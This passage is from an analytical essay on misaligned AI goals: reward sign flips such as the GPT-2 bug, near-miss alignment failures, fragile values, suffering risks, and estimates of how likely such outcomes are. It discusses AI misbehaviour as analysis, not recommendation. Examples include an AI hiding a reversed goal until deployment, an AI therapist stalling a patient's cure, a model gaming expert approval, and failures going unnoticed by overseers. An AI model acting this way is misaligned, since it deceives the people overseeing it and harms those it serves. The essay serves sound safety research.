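Now suppose the AI's reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20, or 5, instead of −1. Under this reward, going round earns the AI about 2.0 per step, because it spends so much time waiting in the common state. Staying at the instrumental goal earns it 5 per step, so it stays there forever, and the true reward is −1 at every step.

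That is the lowest average possible in this world, and worse than the 0 that people would get if the AI did nothing. A −V agent would behave identically, so here a small error that leaves the sign of the final goal intact does as much damage as a full reversal.

The reward of M/20 has this effect whenever ε is below 1/19. More generally, Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, between a state's own reward and what the state leads to has the same effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They also show how an AI could acquire this confusion. If people judge situations partly by where they lead, an AI that learns rewards from their choices in a standard way can, under idealised conditions, mistake a state's prospects for its reward. If ε is 1/50, that AI would get stuck for any M above about 1.02.

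The example is so sensitive because the best state is hard to revisit and the AI can remain indefinitely in an unpleasant but promising state. Both can occur in practice. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It had learned its rewards from people, who approved of progress, and it stopped at the top rung and stayed there.

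*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often start by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI that valued each success for its own sake could keep asking for only one minute, because a cured patient would stop coming. Marklund and colleagues expect the company to notice and fix this, but worry that the AI would then get stuck on some other intermediate step.

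Neither case resembles a hell. The game character is standing on a ladder, and the patient is no better than before. The toy example reaches the bottom of its scale partly because it has only three states, one of which is unpleasant. In a more complex world, an AI that pursued a means instead of the end it serves would cause only as much misery as that means involved.

That could still be a lot if the means requires suffering. Tomasik gives a human example, the Buddhist custom of releasing captive animals out of mercy, which has become a trade in which people buy animals to free them. Some organisations have ordered birds in bulk, and hunters have waited nearby to catch them again. Releasing a bird helps it, but valuing releases for their own sake creates demand for captive birds. Similarly, an AI that earned a point whenever somebody's pain stopped would have a reason to start the pain again.

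### Dull and empty futures

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument that small errors in an AI's goal would be disastrous, but the disasters it describes are not futures full of suffering. It claims that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it were shaped by something that has reliably inherited human values in detail. Yudkowsky supports this with examples of minds that share all human values but one.

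A mind without the human dislike of boredom finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. A mind that values feelings, but not what they are about, has the feeling of making discoveries, finding love and helping friends without doing any of these things. A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, LessWrong's repost of the essay for discussion, describes such futures as "dull, flat, pointless, or empty".

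Not everyone would agree that all of these futures are bad. A classical utilitarian might welcome a universe that repeats one intense pleasure for ever. Yudkowsky himself says only that some single omissions would destroy all value.

It also matters which values he leaves out. Two of the three minds still aim for experiences that people would enjoy, and the third doesn't aim for experiences at all. None of them has lost only its dislike of pain while still needing living creatures. The essay gives good reasons to think that a slightly wrong goal could lose most of what makes the future valuable, but it doesn't establish when bad things would replace what was lost.

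*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is similar in this respect, although it uses the word "catastrophe" throughout. It shows that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe by pursuing almost any fixed goal about outcomes, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. What counts as a catastrophe depends on two benchmarks. The first is the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. The second is the expected value if a capable AI pursues an arbitrary goal that contains no information about what people want. In the cases Marklund and colleagues have in mind, the second is close to zero, because most possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people. They also assume that it isn't negative.

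They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two benchmarks. They explain that they don't mean the sort of catastrophe caused by an AI that maximises the negative of the true reward, which would typically do far worse than one with an arbitrary goal. Their theorem is therefore a reason to worry that people could lose nearly everything they have, but not a reason to expect something worse than death.

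### When an error leads to suffering

The values in these theorems are just numbers, and a low one could represent either an empty universe or one full of suffering. Which it represents depends on facts about the world that the mathematics leaves out, most importantly whether the AI's goal still requires minds that can suffer.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources. Running a neglected mind takes 1 unit, and its life counts as −1. A contented mind takes 2 units, because looking after it uses extra resources, and its life counts as +1. A tormented mind also takes 2 units, and its life counts as −1,000. These numbers are invented.

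| What the AI maximises | What it creates | Total |
|---|---|---|
| V | 50 contented minds | +50 |
| The number of discoveries, which it can make without conscious minds | no minds | 0 |
| The number of minds | 100 neglected minds | −100 |
| −V | 50 tormented minds | −50,000 |

The AI that counts discoveries is missing more of V than the one that counts minds, but it does less harm because it doesn't need anyone who could suffer. The AI that counts minds still has the part of V that calls for people, without the part that protects them. It neglects them much as a farmer might keep hens in small cages to save money, without wanting them to suffer. As in Tomasik's example, the result is worse than an empty universe but far better than what the −V agent does with the same resources.

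Whether the AI neglects the minds also depends on the resources their care would take. If contented minds took the same resources as neglected ones, the AI would have no preference between them. If neglected minds broke down sooner, it would have a reason to treat them well. An omission therefore leads to something worse than death most easily when the goal requires a great number of minds, caring for them takes a lot of resources, and their misery doesn't hinder the AI.

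A different risk comes from values that depend on hardship. People admire courage, which needs danger, and forgiveness, which needs somebody to have done wrong. In V, the harm presumably counts against this admiration, which is why parents don't put their children in serious danger to make them brave. An AI that kept the admiration but lost the dislike of harm would have a reason to create such danger. Like a −V agent, it would cause hardship on purpose, but only hardship that people can respond to admirably, so it would gain nothing from making anyone suffer too much to be brave.

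## Is an almost aligned AI more dangerous than an unaligned one?

A goal that contains more of V can do more harm. For example, the AI that counted minds did more harm than the one that counted discoveries. If this happens often, efforts to align an AI could make the outcome worse until they succeed completely.

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik defines a near-miss catastrophe in a way that covers people as well as machines. It happens when A tries to give B a goal, the goal changes slightly on the way, and the outcome is worse than if A had never tried. In his example, Anthony wants people to care about animals and protect the environment. He persuades Briana, but she then notices how much misery there is in the wild and campaigns to reduce wild habitats. By Anthony's values, this is worse than if she had taken up something unrelated, such as stamp collecting.

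### The near-miss argument

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion, which come from different writers.

1. Most goals lead merely to death. Yudkowsky claims this on Arbital about simple utility functions.
2. Finding the worst states takes information about human values. Yudkowsky points out that whatever identifies all of V also identifies V's lowest points. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, likewise argue that the very worst outcomes depend on the information in an AI's models of people.
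3. Alignment work supplies that information. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that much safety research has an AI learn what people want from what they say, do or approve of.
4. So some failures of alignment work are worse than no attempt. Tomasik argues that moving an AI's goal from paperclips towards human values makes it more likely that the goal ends up almost right, and that many such AIs could plausibly cause much more suffering than a paperclip maximiser.

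The conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that an error can change what an AI does with its information without destroying the information. Kumar and Garrabrant expect bugs to work like this. They imagine developers who want an AI to do one limited task but make such a bad mistake that it pursues some objective without limit. If the sign of that objective is also wrong, an objective about solving puzzles is better than one about human preferences.

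Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that some failures are worse than not trying. Whether trying is more dangerous overall depends on how often each result occurs. Suppose that without alignment work extinction is certain, and that with it there is a 10% chance of flourishing. A share f of the failures end in torment and the rest in extinction. With the invented values from the first section, the attempt is worth

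0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10,000f,

which is above zero only if f is below 1 in 900. With a 50% chance of success, f could be as high as 1 in 100. The near-miss argument by itself gives no value for f.

### What "near" means

The programs for V and −V can differ by one symbol, which is why Yudkowsky calls them neighbours in design space, but the two goals rank outcomes in exactly opposite order.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure of this second kind of distance, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It first removes differences that can't affect which strategy is best, such as a bonus that the AI receives on entering a state and pays back on leaving. It then takes a sample of possible situations, calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards, and converts it into a distance:

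D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Two rewards that always rise and fall together have a ρ of 1 and a distance of 0. V and −V have a ρ of −1, so their distance is √(2/2) = 1, the largest possible. Unrelated rewards have a ρ of 0 and a distance of about 0.71.

The next table applies the formula to the four outcomes in the first section (flourishing, paperclips, extinction and torment). It gives them equal weight and counts "a few" paperclips as 0 and the maximum as 1.

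| Goal | ρ with V | Distance from V | What the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| V with every number tripled | 1 | 0 | flourishing |
| V with a floor at death | 0.34 | 0.57 | flourishing |
| Number of paperclips | 0.33 | 0.58 | paperclips |
| −V | −1 | **1** | torment |

By this measure, a paperclip maximiser is closer to V than the −V agent is. The table also shows that distance is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The floored V and the paperclip goal are almost equally far from V, but one leads to flourishing and the other to everyone's death. This is because EPIC compares the scores of all the outcomes, whereas the agent's choice depends only on which outcome scores highest.

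A partial error can stay hidden for this reason. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an AI that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The AI correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. If the correct scores are 2, 1 and 0, the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the correct one is 0.5, so EPIC detects an error that people watching the AI would have missed.

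But EPIC can detect an error only if the sample includes the situations where the error matters. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a maze where an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. They made a faulty reward that was correct everywhere except near one spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. An agent moving at random rarely reached that spot, so with a sample of random moves, EPIC put the distance between the faulty and correct rewards at only 0.017. Adding an expert's moves to the sample raised the distance to 0.397. Agents trained on the faulty reward scored −30.4 on average by the correct reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the correct one.

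A cruder method is to subtract one set of rewards from the other and measure the size of the differences. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, this can make opposite goals look almost identical. If we divide every value of V by a trillion, the values of V and −V are all close to zero, and so to each other, but the two goals still disagree about every pair of outcomes that V doesn't score equally. *STARC* also criticises EPIC for not limiting the worst-case loss, as the paper defines it, and proposes a family of measures that does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses one of these measures, and a distance near 1 again means that two rewards rank strategies in roughly opposite ways.

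The near-miss argument depends on the programmer's sense of "near", because it is about which mistakes could turn one AI into another. Kumar and Garrabrant define closeness by how badly bugs have made a system deviate from its intended design. In this sense, V and −V are close in a program that stores the sign in one place, as the training code for GPT-2 did, but not in a finished neural network, which has no such place. Closeness doesn't make a sign flip likely, because a program has a huge number of possible one-character errors and most don't reverse anything.

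### Knowing what people value

An AI can know what people value without caring about it. A paperclip maximiser clever enough to take over the world would understand people very well, since it would have to outwit them. It would know which outcomes they dread, but that knowledge alone would give it no reason to bring them about. Tomasik accepts that an advanced AI would eventually understand what its makers intended, but questions whether it would care. For a sign flip to cause torment, information about what people value has to be part of the AI's goal or closely tied to it.

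This matters for the third premise, because an AI no longer gets most of its knowledge of human values from alignment work. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since built language models, which learn about human values from human text before any alignment training begins. Alignment training then connects this knowledge to the model's behaviour.

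Developers would tie an AI's behaviour to human preferences to some extent even if nobody worried about catastrophe, because customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Cutting alignment research might therefore produce an AI whose developers had made that connection carelessly, rather than one that has nothing to do with human values. The argument compares alignment work with no attempt at all, which may no longer be an option.

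Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about AIs that model people because their failures are harder to notice. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and experts find the design convincing. If the AI knows nothing about what people find convincing, the experts' approval is good evidence that the design works. If it does know, the design may be better at convincing experts than at serving the city. They compare this to a student who practises on past exam papers, which makes the student's marks a weaker measure of how well they know the subject. An almost aligned AI could therefore pass tests that would expose an AI with a stranger goal.

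### Suffering caused by unaligned AI

Yudkowsky's claim that most goals merely kill us is only about humans. An AI that has killed everyone might still create other minds that suffer, and Sotala and Gloor describe two ways this could happen even if the AI has no interest in suffering.

An AI might build workers that feel pain. Evolution produced pain, which guides animals' behaviour, so it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. An AI that needed a great many robots or software agents might find the same solution and have no reason to avoid it. Sotala and Gloor add that such workers might feel little happiness to make up for the pain. They cite a psychological theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing in fear, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's skills and resources. An AI that needed only obedient workers might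 have little use for play. This is speculation based on a theory about human emotions, and an AI might find a method that involves no feelings.

The other possibility is what Bostrom calls "mind crime". An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through experiments to study their psychology, and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals, to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations.

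How much suffering an indifferent AI would cause depends on what it takes to suffer, which nobody knows. If very simple programs can suffer, the AI would probably run vast numbers of them, but it would run fewer programs that suffer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

Some near misses might cause less suffering than a paperclip maximiser. Tomasik suggests that even an AI that filled the universe with disturbed minds might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agony, such as being eaten alive. A paperclip maximiser would not avoid such agony if it were part of a useful simulation. Tomasik adds that many near-miss AIs might misunderstand what sentience is and so create far less of it than a fully aligned AI would. But Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an AI built to model human preferences is more likely to create conscious simulations by accident,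 because its models of people may share whatever makes people matter morally.

The first premise is therefore much better supported as a claim about what happens to humanity than as a claim about suffering in general. A −V agent would cause far more suffering than an indifferent AI with the same resources, but if nearly all failures produce indifferent AIs, the suffering they cause as a by-product could still add up to more than −V agents would cause.

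### Tomasik's risk curve

Tomasik draws a curve for near-miss risk that resembles the Laffer curve, which shows how tax revenue depends on the tax rate. A rate of 0% raises nothing, and a rate of 100% may raise nothing either if people stop earning, so revenue peaks somewhere in between. Near-miss risk depends on the amount of alignment research in a similar way. With no research, the AI's goal has nothing to do with human values, so a near miss is almost impossible. With perfect research, the AI is fully aligned and there is no miss. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research increases it if we are before the peak and reduces it if we are past it.

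The shape of this curve and the position of its peak are conjecture. Tomasik reasons from the two end points and has no measurements between them. If the end points are correct and there is any near-miss risk, the curve must rise and then fall at least once, but it could have several peaks. The left end point is also doubtful if AIs learn about human values even without alignment research, as today's language models do.

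An invented model shows how such a curve could arise. Suppose aligning an AI means getting ten separate things right, each with the same chance of success. Getting exactly one wrong is a near miss, and getting two or more wrong is a wide miss.

| Chance of getting each thing right | All ten right | Near miss | Wide miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 70% | 3% | 12% | 85% |
| 90% | 35% | **39%** | 26% |
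| 99% | 90% | 9% | under 1% |

If ten things have to go right, near misses are most likely when each has a 90% chance of going right. With a hundred things, that figure rises to 99%, so we can't tell when near misses are most likely without knowing how many things have to go right. The model also exaggerates the danger by counting every outcome with exactly one mistake as a near miss, when many of those mistakes would only make the future duller.

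On the left side of the peak, research raises the chances of both success and a near miss. Going from 70% to 90% in the table adds about 32 percentage points to the chance of complete success and about 27 to the chance of a near miss. If a wide miss is worth 0, this is an improvement as long as the average near miss is no more than about 1.2 times as bad as success is good. That average depends mostly on how many near misses resemble a sign flip. Going from 90% to 99% is an improvement however bad near misses are, because it makes success more likely and both kinds of failure less likely.

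### One chance in a million

For someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering, Tomasik's guess that the future will by default hold a millionth of the suffering it could hold has an uncomfortable consequence. Let 1 stand for the largest possible amount of suffering, so the default is 10⁻⁶. Suppose people give a powerful AI the goal of preventing suffering. If this works, suffering falls to 0. If the goal's sign flips, which happens with probability p, it rises to 1. The expected amount is then

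p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

This is more than the default whenever the flip probability p is above one in a million. If p is 1 in 100,000, giving the AI this goal would make expected suffering ten times as high as the default.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and each of its assumptions can be changed. Let d be the default amount, f the fraction of it that the AI would remove if it worked, and g the share of the maximum that a flipped AI would reach. When p is small, the goal does more harm than good if

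p × g > f × d.

With Tomasik's numbers, f and g are both 1 and d is 10⁻⁶. If a working AI removed only a tenth of the default suffering, the threshold would fall to one in 10 million. If people stopped a flipped AI when it had caused a thousandth of the maximum, the threshold would rise to one in a thousand. It would also rise to one in a thousand if indifferent AIs or cruel people would cause a thousandth of the possible suffering by default. All three numbers are guesses, and d could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

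The calculation also assumes that a flipped AI would cause extra suffering only if somebody had told it that suffering matters. But nearly everyone dislikes suffering, so almost any attempt to describe V would count it as bad, and an AI pursuing −V would seek it however many campaigners there were. One more person who cares about human suffering therefore adds much less risk than the calculation implies. The calculation applies better to concern for creatures that most people ignore, like the insects in the first section.

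The same reasoning gives almost the opposite result for someone who values happiness. If the future would by default contain a millionth of the possible happiness, a sign flip could remove only that millionth, while success would add nearly all the rest. The table compares several views, using Tomasik's default for both happiness and suffering. A value of 1 is the greatest possible happiness.

| What someone values | Default | If the goal works | If it flips | Harmful if the chance of a flip is above |
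|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less suffering | −0.000001 | 0 | −1 | **1 in a million** |
| More happiness | +0.000001 | +1 | 0 | 99.9999% |
| Both, equally | 0 | +1 | −1 | 50% |
| Both, with suffering counting 100 times as much | about −0.0001 | +1 | −100 | about 1 in 101 |

The difference arises because suffering and happiness both start out rare compared with what is possible, so there is little suffering to remove and little happiness to lose. Someone who cares about both can accept much more risk because success brings a large gain. The threshold in the last row is about the same as in the first section's gamble, where torment was also 100 times as bad as flourishing was good.

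Tomasik doesn't conclude that people should stop opposing suffering. He has no settled view on whether the calculation shows that concern for suffering is harmful overall, and he suspects that this concern does a lot of good, at least among people who can research questions like this one. He is less sure whether anyone should try to write it explicitly into an AI.

### What an aligned AI could prevent

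The calculation leaves out suffering that an aligned AI would have prevented. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence with good values could prevent almost any bad outcome if it became what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority at the top of the world order.

One danger it could prevent is competition that makes lives miserable. Bostrom imagines an economy in which most minds are digital copies of human brains that work constantly. If anxious copies were more productive than happy ones, firms that used happy copies would lose business, and misery could spread without anyone wanting it. Another danger is cruelty for entertainment. Players of today's computer games can kill thousands of characters in one game, and a future civilisation might make such characters conscious.

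Sotala and Gloor also report reasons for optimism. West (2017) argues that people are mostly lazy rather than evil, so they will give up cruel practices such as factory farming once something more efficient comes along. Shulman (2012) considers civilisations that use some of their resources to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If both take the same energy to produce, even a weak preference for pleasure would lead to more pleasure than suffering overall. The more convincing we find these arguments, the less suffering we should expect an aligned AI to prevent.

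How much suffering an aligned AI would prevent also depends on whose values it has. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and an AI that faithfully served the values behind this might continue the slaughter on a much larger scale. They also consider an AI that gives every living person a planet or galaxy to run without rules, which would practically guarantee that some people used theirs for cruelty. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to values like that could make suffering permanent even if its code had no errors. Sotala and Gloor accept that an AI aiming for a slightly wrong version of utopia could cause much more suffering than one with a completely different goal, but they expect alignment research to reduce the danger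 because most people don't want such outcomes.

Tomasik says it isn't obvious that near-miss AIs pose a greater total risk of suffering than paperclip maximisers or fully aligned AIs. He allows that sign flips and more realistic errors like them, even if very unlikely, might be devastating enough to make near misses the worst category, but he says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion. His hesitation seems right to me, since the answer depends on how often near misses resemble sign flips and on what it takes to suffer.

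### What follows for alignment research

Yudkowsky, Tomasik, and Kumar and Garrabrant don't ask for less alignment research. The most direct argument for less safety work comes from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, and it doesn't depend on human values. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her falling. It would be kinder to refuse, because a fall from four feet would only break a few bones. Similarly, if an AI is bound to fail eventually, safety measures that only postpone the failure until the AI is more powerful make it worse.

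Every fall above a certain height is fatal, so chalk that helps a climber go higher than that doesn't make a fall any worse. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the harm from an AI's failures may have no such limit, since an AI could do worse than kill people, for example by torturing them.

Their argument depends heavily on failure being certain. If safety measures halve the chance of failure and make any failure one and a half times as bad, the expected harm falls by a quarter. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the possible harm may grow without limit, so safety measures would have to become almost perfect to offset it, and those measures depend on fallible people and devices. They present the argument as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe.

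Mediocre safety work can also increase danger in a more ordinary way, by making products good enough to sell. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that threw away the family photographs, so its makers have to solve a small alignment problem first. The profits then pay for more powerful AIs, on which the same methods may not work. Nielsen (2025) similarly argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He worries mainly about the power superintelligence would give people and the dangerous technologies it would make easier to build, so he thinks even a well-aligned AI wouldn't remove the danger.

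Kumar and Garrabrant call for more research on AIs that don't model people, alongside research on those that do. They argue that developers should model people very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea. This fits Tomasik's curve, on which the danger is greatest in the middle. They don't consider their arguments decisive, and accept that an AI with no model of people may be hard to put to good use. Yudkowsky argues more narrowly that the first advanced AIs should not try to learn human values in general. Tomasik thinks that research on avoiding near misses would probably achieve more than changing the total amount of alignment research.

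Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment research as well as work on safeguards against suffering. People with different values will disagree about measures that make extinction less likely but suffering more likely, or the reverse. Sotala and Gloor suggest concentrating on measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, which people with very different values could support.

Yudkowsky now gives the subject little weight in his public arguments. He and Nate Soares created the website If Anyone Builds It to accompany their 2025 book. Its page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone, and warns against letting niche scenarios distract from that. The niche scenarios are all those in which an AI keeps people alive, and sign flips are only a small part of these. This is compatible with his earlier page, which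 treated fates worse than death as unlikely but bad enough to design against.

He and Soares don't want anyone to build a superintelligence soon, whatever its goal. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, they write that humanity should build one someday, but only after taking the time to understand the problem far better. Waiting could also let researchers get past the peak of Tomasik's curve before anyone builds a powerful AI, since research creates near-miss risk only if someone builds one while the research is incomplete.

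## How likely is such an outcome?

Nobody has measured how likely a sign flip is to cause something worse than death. The GPT-2 bug shows that a reversal can happen, but we can't estimate how often such bugs would cause a catastrophe from one that didn't. Some people have offered estimates, mostly in a 2020 LessWrong discussion. These range from about 1 in 3,000 to less than 1 in a million, partly because people were answering different questions.

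### Four conditions

A sign flip leads to a worse-than-death outcome only if all of these are true of the same AI:

1. Its goal represents human values accurately, including what people dread.
2. An error reverses that goal and damages nothing else that the AI needs.
3. The AI is capable enough to act on a large scale.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

According to one answer in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, the LessWrong thread with most of the estimates, such an outcome requires everything about the AI to be nearly perfect except for one bit, which "naively suggests a probability near zero". According to the same answer, if the AI's description of human values were wrong, the flipped AI would just use people as fuel and building material.

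Anirandis, the LessWrong user who started the thread, objected that the GPT-2 bug seemed to be exactly this kind of case. The reply was that GPT-2 was far from perfect and its output far from maximally bad, and that reversing the reward of a future model that wrote programs would make it produce garbage code, which is mostly harmless. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-2 didn't produce garbage. A reversed score with an intact KL penalty can give fluent text, and it could also give working code if the score measured something other than whether the code worked.

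The second condition still rules out most sign errors. If a forum lists comments by score, with the highest first, reversing the order puts the worst comments at the top. But if a programmer makes each upvote subtract a point instead of adding one, the top comments will be the ones nobody has voted on, which is not the worst possible list. Some training programs give an AI a bonus for trying new strategies. Reversing that bonus would discourage the AI from exploring, so it would probably learn very little.

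### Multiplying the conditions

The chance that all four conditions hold is

P(1) × P(2 if 1 holds) × P(3 if 1 and 2 hold) × P(4 if 1, 2 and 3 hold).

Estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results is correct only if the conditions are independent. The table compares two sets of invented numbers for a single AI project. Both columns could describe the same world, in which 10% of all AIs are capable enough and people fail to stop 1% of all faulty AIs. In the right-hand column, each probability applies to AIs that already meet the earlier conditions.

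| Condition | Treated as independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate goal | 10% | 10% |
| Clean reversal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Capable enough | 10% | 90% |
| Nobody stops it | 1% | 30% |
| **All four** | 1 in 100 million | **about 1 in 370,000** |

The correlated figure is 270 times as high. The reason to expect a correlation is that an AI needs to understand the world well to represent human values accurately, and an AI with that much understanding is likely to be capable in other ways and harder to stop.

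But the correlation could go the other way. Anirandis argues that a team careful enough to build a reasonably aligned AI would work hard to find bugs, and would be unlikely to miss one as obvious as a sign error. If such a team failed to stop 0.1% of capable flipped AIs instead of 30%, the total would drop to about 1 in 110 million. So the result depends heavily on whether we expect accurate goals to come with dangerous abilities, careful developers or both.

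Anirandis also worries that a reversal could happen in many different ways. When the chances of these routes are small, they roughly add up, so ten equally likely routes would make a reversal about ten times as likely as one alone. If one route is much more likely than the rest combined, the others add little to the total.

Because each number is uncertain, the estimate also depends on whether we use the middle value or the average. Suppose we think the chance of some condition is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The middle value is 1 in 1,000, but the average is about 1 in 30, almost all of which comes from the highest value. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when conditional probabilities are this uncertain. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI of any kind is about 1.6%, and sign flips would account for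 only part of that.

The middle value is a better guide to what kind of world we probably live in. But if we weigh outcomes by their probability, the average is the right number for deciding whether to pay for a precaution, because most of the expected harm comes from the small chance that the risk is high.

### The estimates on LessWrong

Anirandis asked whether the GPT-2 bug made this sort of catastrophe less far-fetched than people had believed. An optimistic commenter replied that developers would turn off an AI that was doing the opposite of what they wanted, as OpenAI had done, and that the AI wouldn't learn fast enough to prevent this. (OpenAI's developers had in fact noticed the bug only after the run was over.)

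The optimist thought an AI trained from scratch on the negative of its intended goal had less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone before anyone noticed. The AI would very likely learn nothing. The optimist had made this mistake many times and seen that result.

The optimist was probably Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Anirandis later mentions asking Shah about sign flips in a question thread, and attributes to him an argument that matches the optimist's. The estimate also fits Shah's general outlook. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, which recounts a conversation with him while he was a PhD student at Berkeley, reports that he estimated a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. He expected AI to develop fairly gradually and researchers to correct safety problems as they came up.

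A more worried commenter wrote that the optimist's argument had lowered their estimate about tenfold. They hadn't settled on a number beforehand, but thought they would have said about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. Their revised estimate would then be about 1 in 30,000, with a range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000.

The two estimates are for different events. The optimist's one in a million is the chance that everyone dies if the reversal has already happened. The worried commenter's figure seems to be for the whole catastrophe, including the chance that the bug occurs. If one advanced AI project in ten trained on a reversed goal at some point, the optimist's figure for the whole catastrophe would be under 1 in 10 million per project. The two therefore probably disagree by more than the gap between their stated estimates.

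They also had different reasons for not giving lower estimates. The optimist was wary of very small probabilities in general. The worried commenter pointed out that a reversal had already happened at a major AI company, and thought that greater care would reduce the chance by only a factor of ten or so. The earlier reversal is a good reason to expect more sign errors, which the optimist also expected, but it is little evidence of whether a reversed AI would have an accurate picture of human values or the power to act on it.

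Most of the worried commenter's remaining concerns were about the fourth condition. An AI might learn faster than expected, the people in charge might be grossly negligent, or bad luck might keep them from noticing the problem. Training might also skip the stage where the AI is misaligned but too weak to do much damage.

Other answers in the thread give reasons for a lower estimate. One commenter argues that a reversed reward could end up in control only if developers ran the process without checksums, which are calculations that reveal whether data have changed. This argument applies better to corrupted memory than to a programmer's mistake, since a checksum on the wrong code only confirms that nobody has altered it. The same commenter doubts that society will train a single AI by reinforcement learning and hand the economy over to it, and expects many interlocking systems instead. That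 would limit what one flipped AI could do, unless the systems shared a reward model and therefore the error.

The answer that put the chance of a sign flip catastrophe near zero also suggests that a worse-than-death outcome might be nearly certain, even without a sign flip, if people created AIs by copying human brains and putting the copies through a harsh process of selection. A human mind is the closest thing we know to a mind that would torture people, because some humans already do.

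### Which kind of AI do developers build?

The optimist's estimate was for an AI that still had everything to learn when its reward was reversed. The optimist found a flip more plausible if developers took an AI that already knew a great deal and was very capable, then gave it a goal written as a program, which it interpreted literally. The optimist seriously doubted that AI would work like this. If it did, they added, people should worry about specifying the goal correctly at all, and a sign flip would be just one way to get it wrong.

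Today's language models fit neither description, because they first learn about the world from a huge amount of text and developers then train them on rewards. A model therefore already knows a lot about the world by the time a reversed reward could affect it. GPT-2 had been through the same two stages, which is why the reversal produced a model that wrote fluent text rather than one that had learned nothing. The optimist's most likely outcome did not occur in this best-known real case, and the estimate of one in a million doesn't apply directly to models trained this way.

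Training on rewards adjusts a model's weights in many small steps rather than inserting a goal all at once, and the model's behaviour changes along the way. When OpenAI's o3-mini was rewarded for wrong answers, it sometimes described its bad persona in its written reasoning, where a reader could have caught it.

Developers do insert a goal when they give a trained model written instructions, and they could easily write "maximise" where they meant "minimise". But a capable assistant told to maximise the number of customer complaints can use its knowledge to guess that the instruction is a mistake. It might still follow the instruction, but it doesn't have to take it literally, as the program in the optimist's example would.

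An AI could also hide a flipped goal. Anirandis asked whether such an AI might behave well during training and turn on people once they deployed it. The optimist thought this unlikely because an AI needs time to learn how to deceive, unless it has its abilities before it gets its goal. Today's models know what deception is before reward training begins, so this reply is weaker for them than for an AI that starts reward training knowing nothing.

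There is a better reason to doubt that a model would hide a flip that was present from the start of reward training. A reversed reward penalises answers that the reward model scores highly, so a model that concealed its aims by giving good answers would do badly, and training would push it towards openly bad ones. This protection disappears if the reversal affects only situations that the developers don't check, or if it happens after they have finished checking.

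Anirandis came to worry more about the later kind of error, and quoted an example from the writer Gwern. A programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database without updating all the programs that read it. An AI that is still learning while in use then starts working against the target it used to pursue. By then the AI would be capable and its users would trust it, so the third condition would already hold. The danger is smaller for a model whose weights stay fixed while people use it, because a reversed reward couldn't affect the model until the next round of training.

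### Would anyone notice?

Developers usually follow a training run on a dashboard that plots average reward over time. If the dashboard plots the flipped reward, the curve will rise as the model gets worse.

The invented example with four continuations in the section on GPT-2 shows how convincing this could look. The original model's average score was 0.14. Training with the correct signs raised it to about 1.7 by making the cheerful continuation common. Training with the score reversed made the explicit continuation dominant, and the true average fell to about −3.9. A dashboard with the same error would show a rise from −0.14 to about +3.9, so the reversed run would appear to improve more than the correct one.

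Tests on held-out examples would miss reversed labels in the same way. Finding either error requires information that doesn't depend on the faulty sign, such as the text itself.

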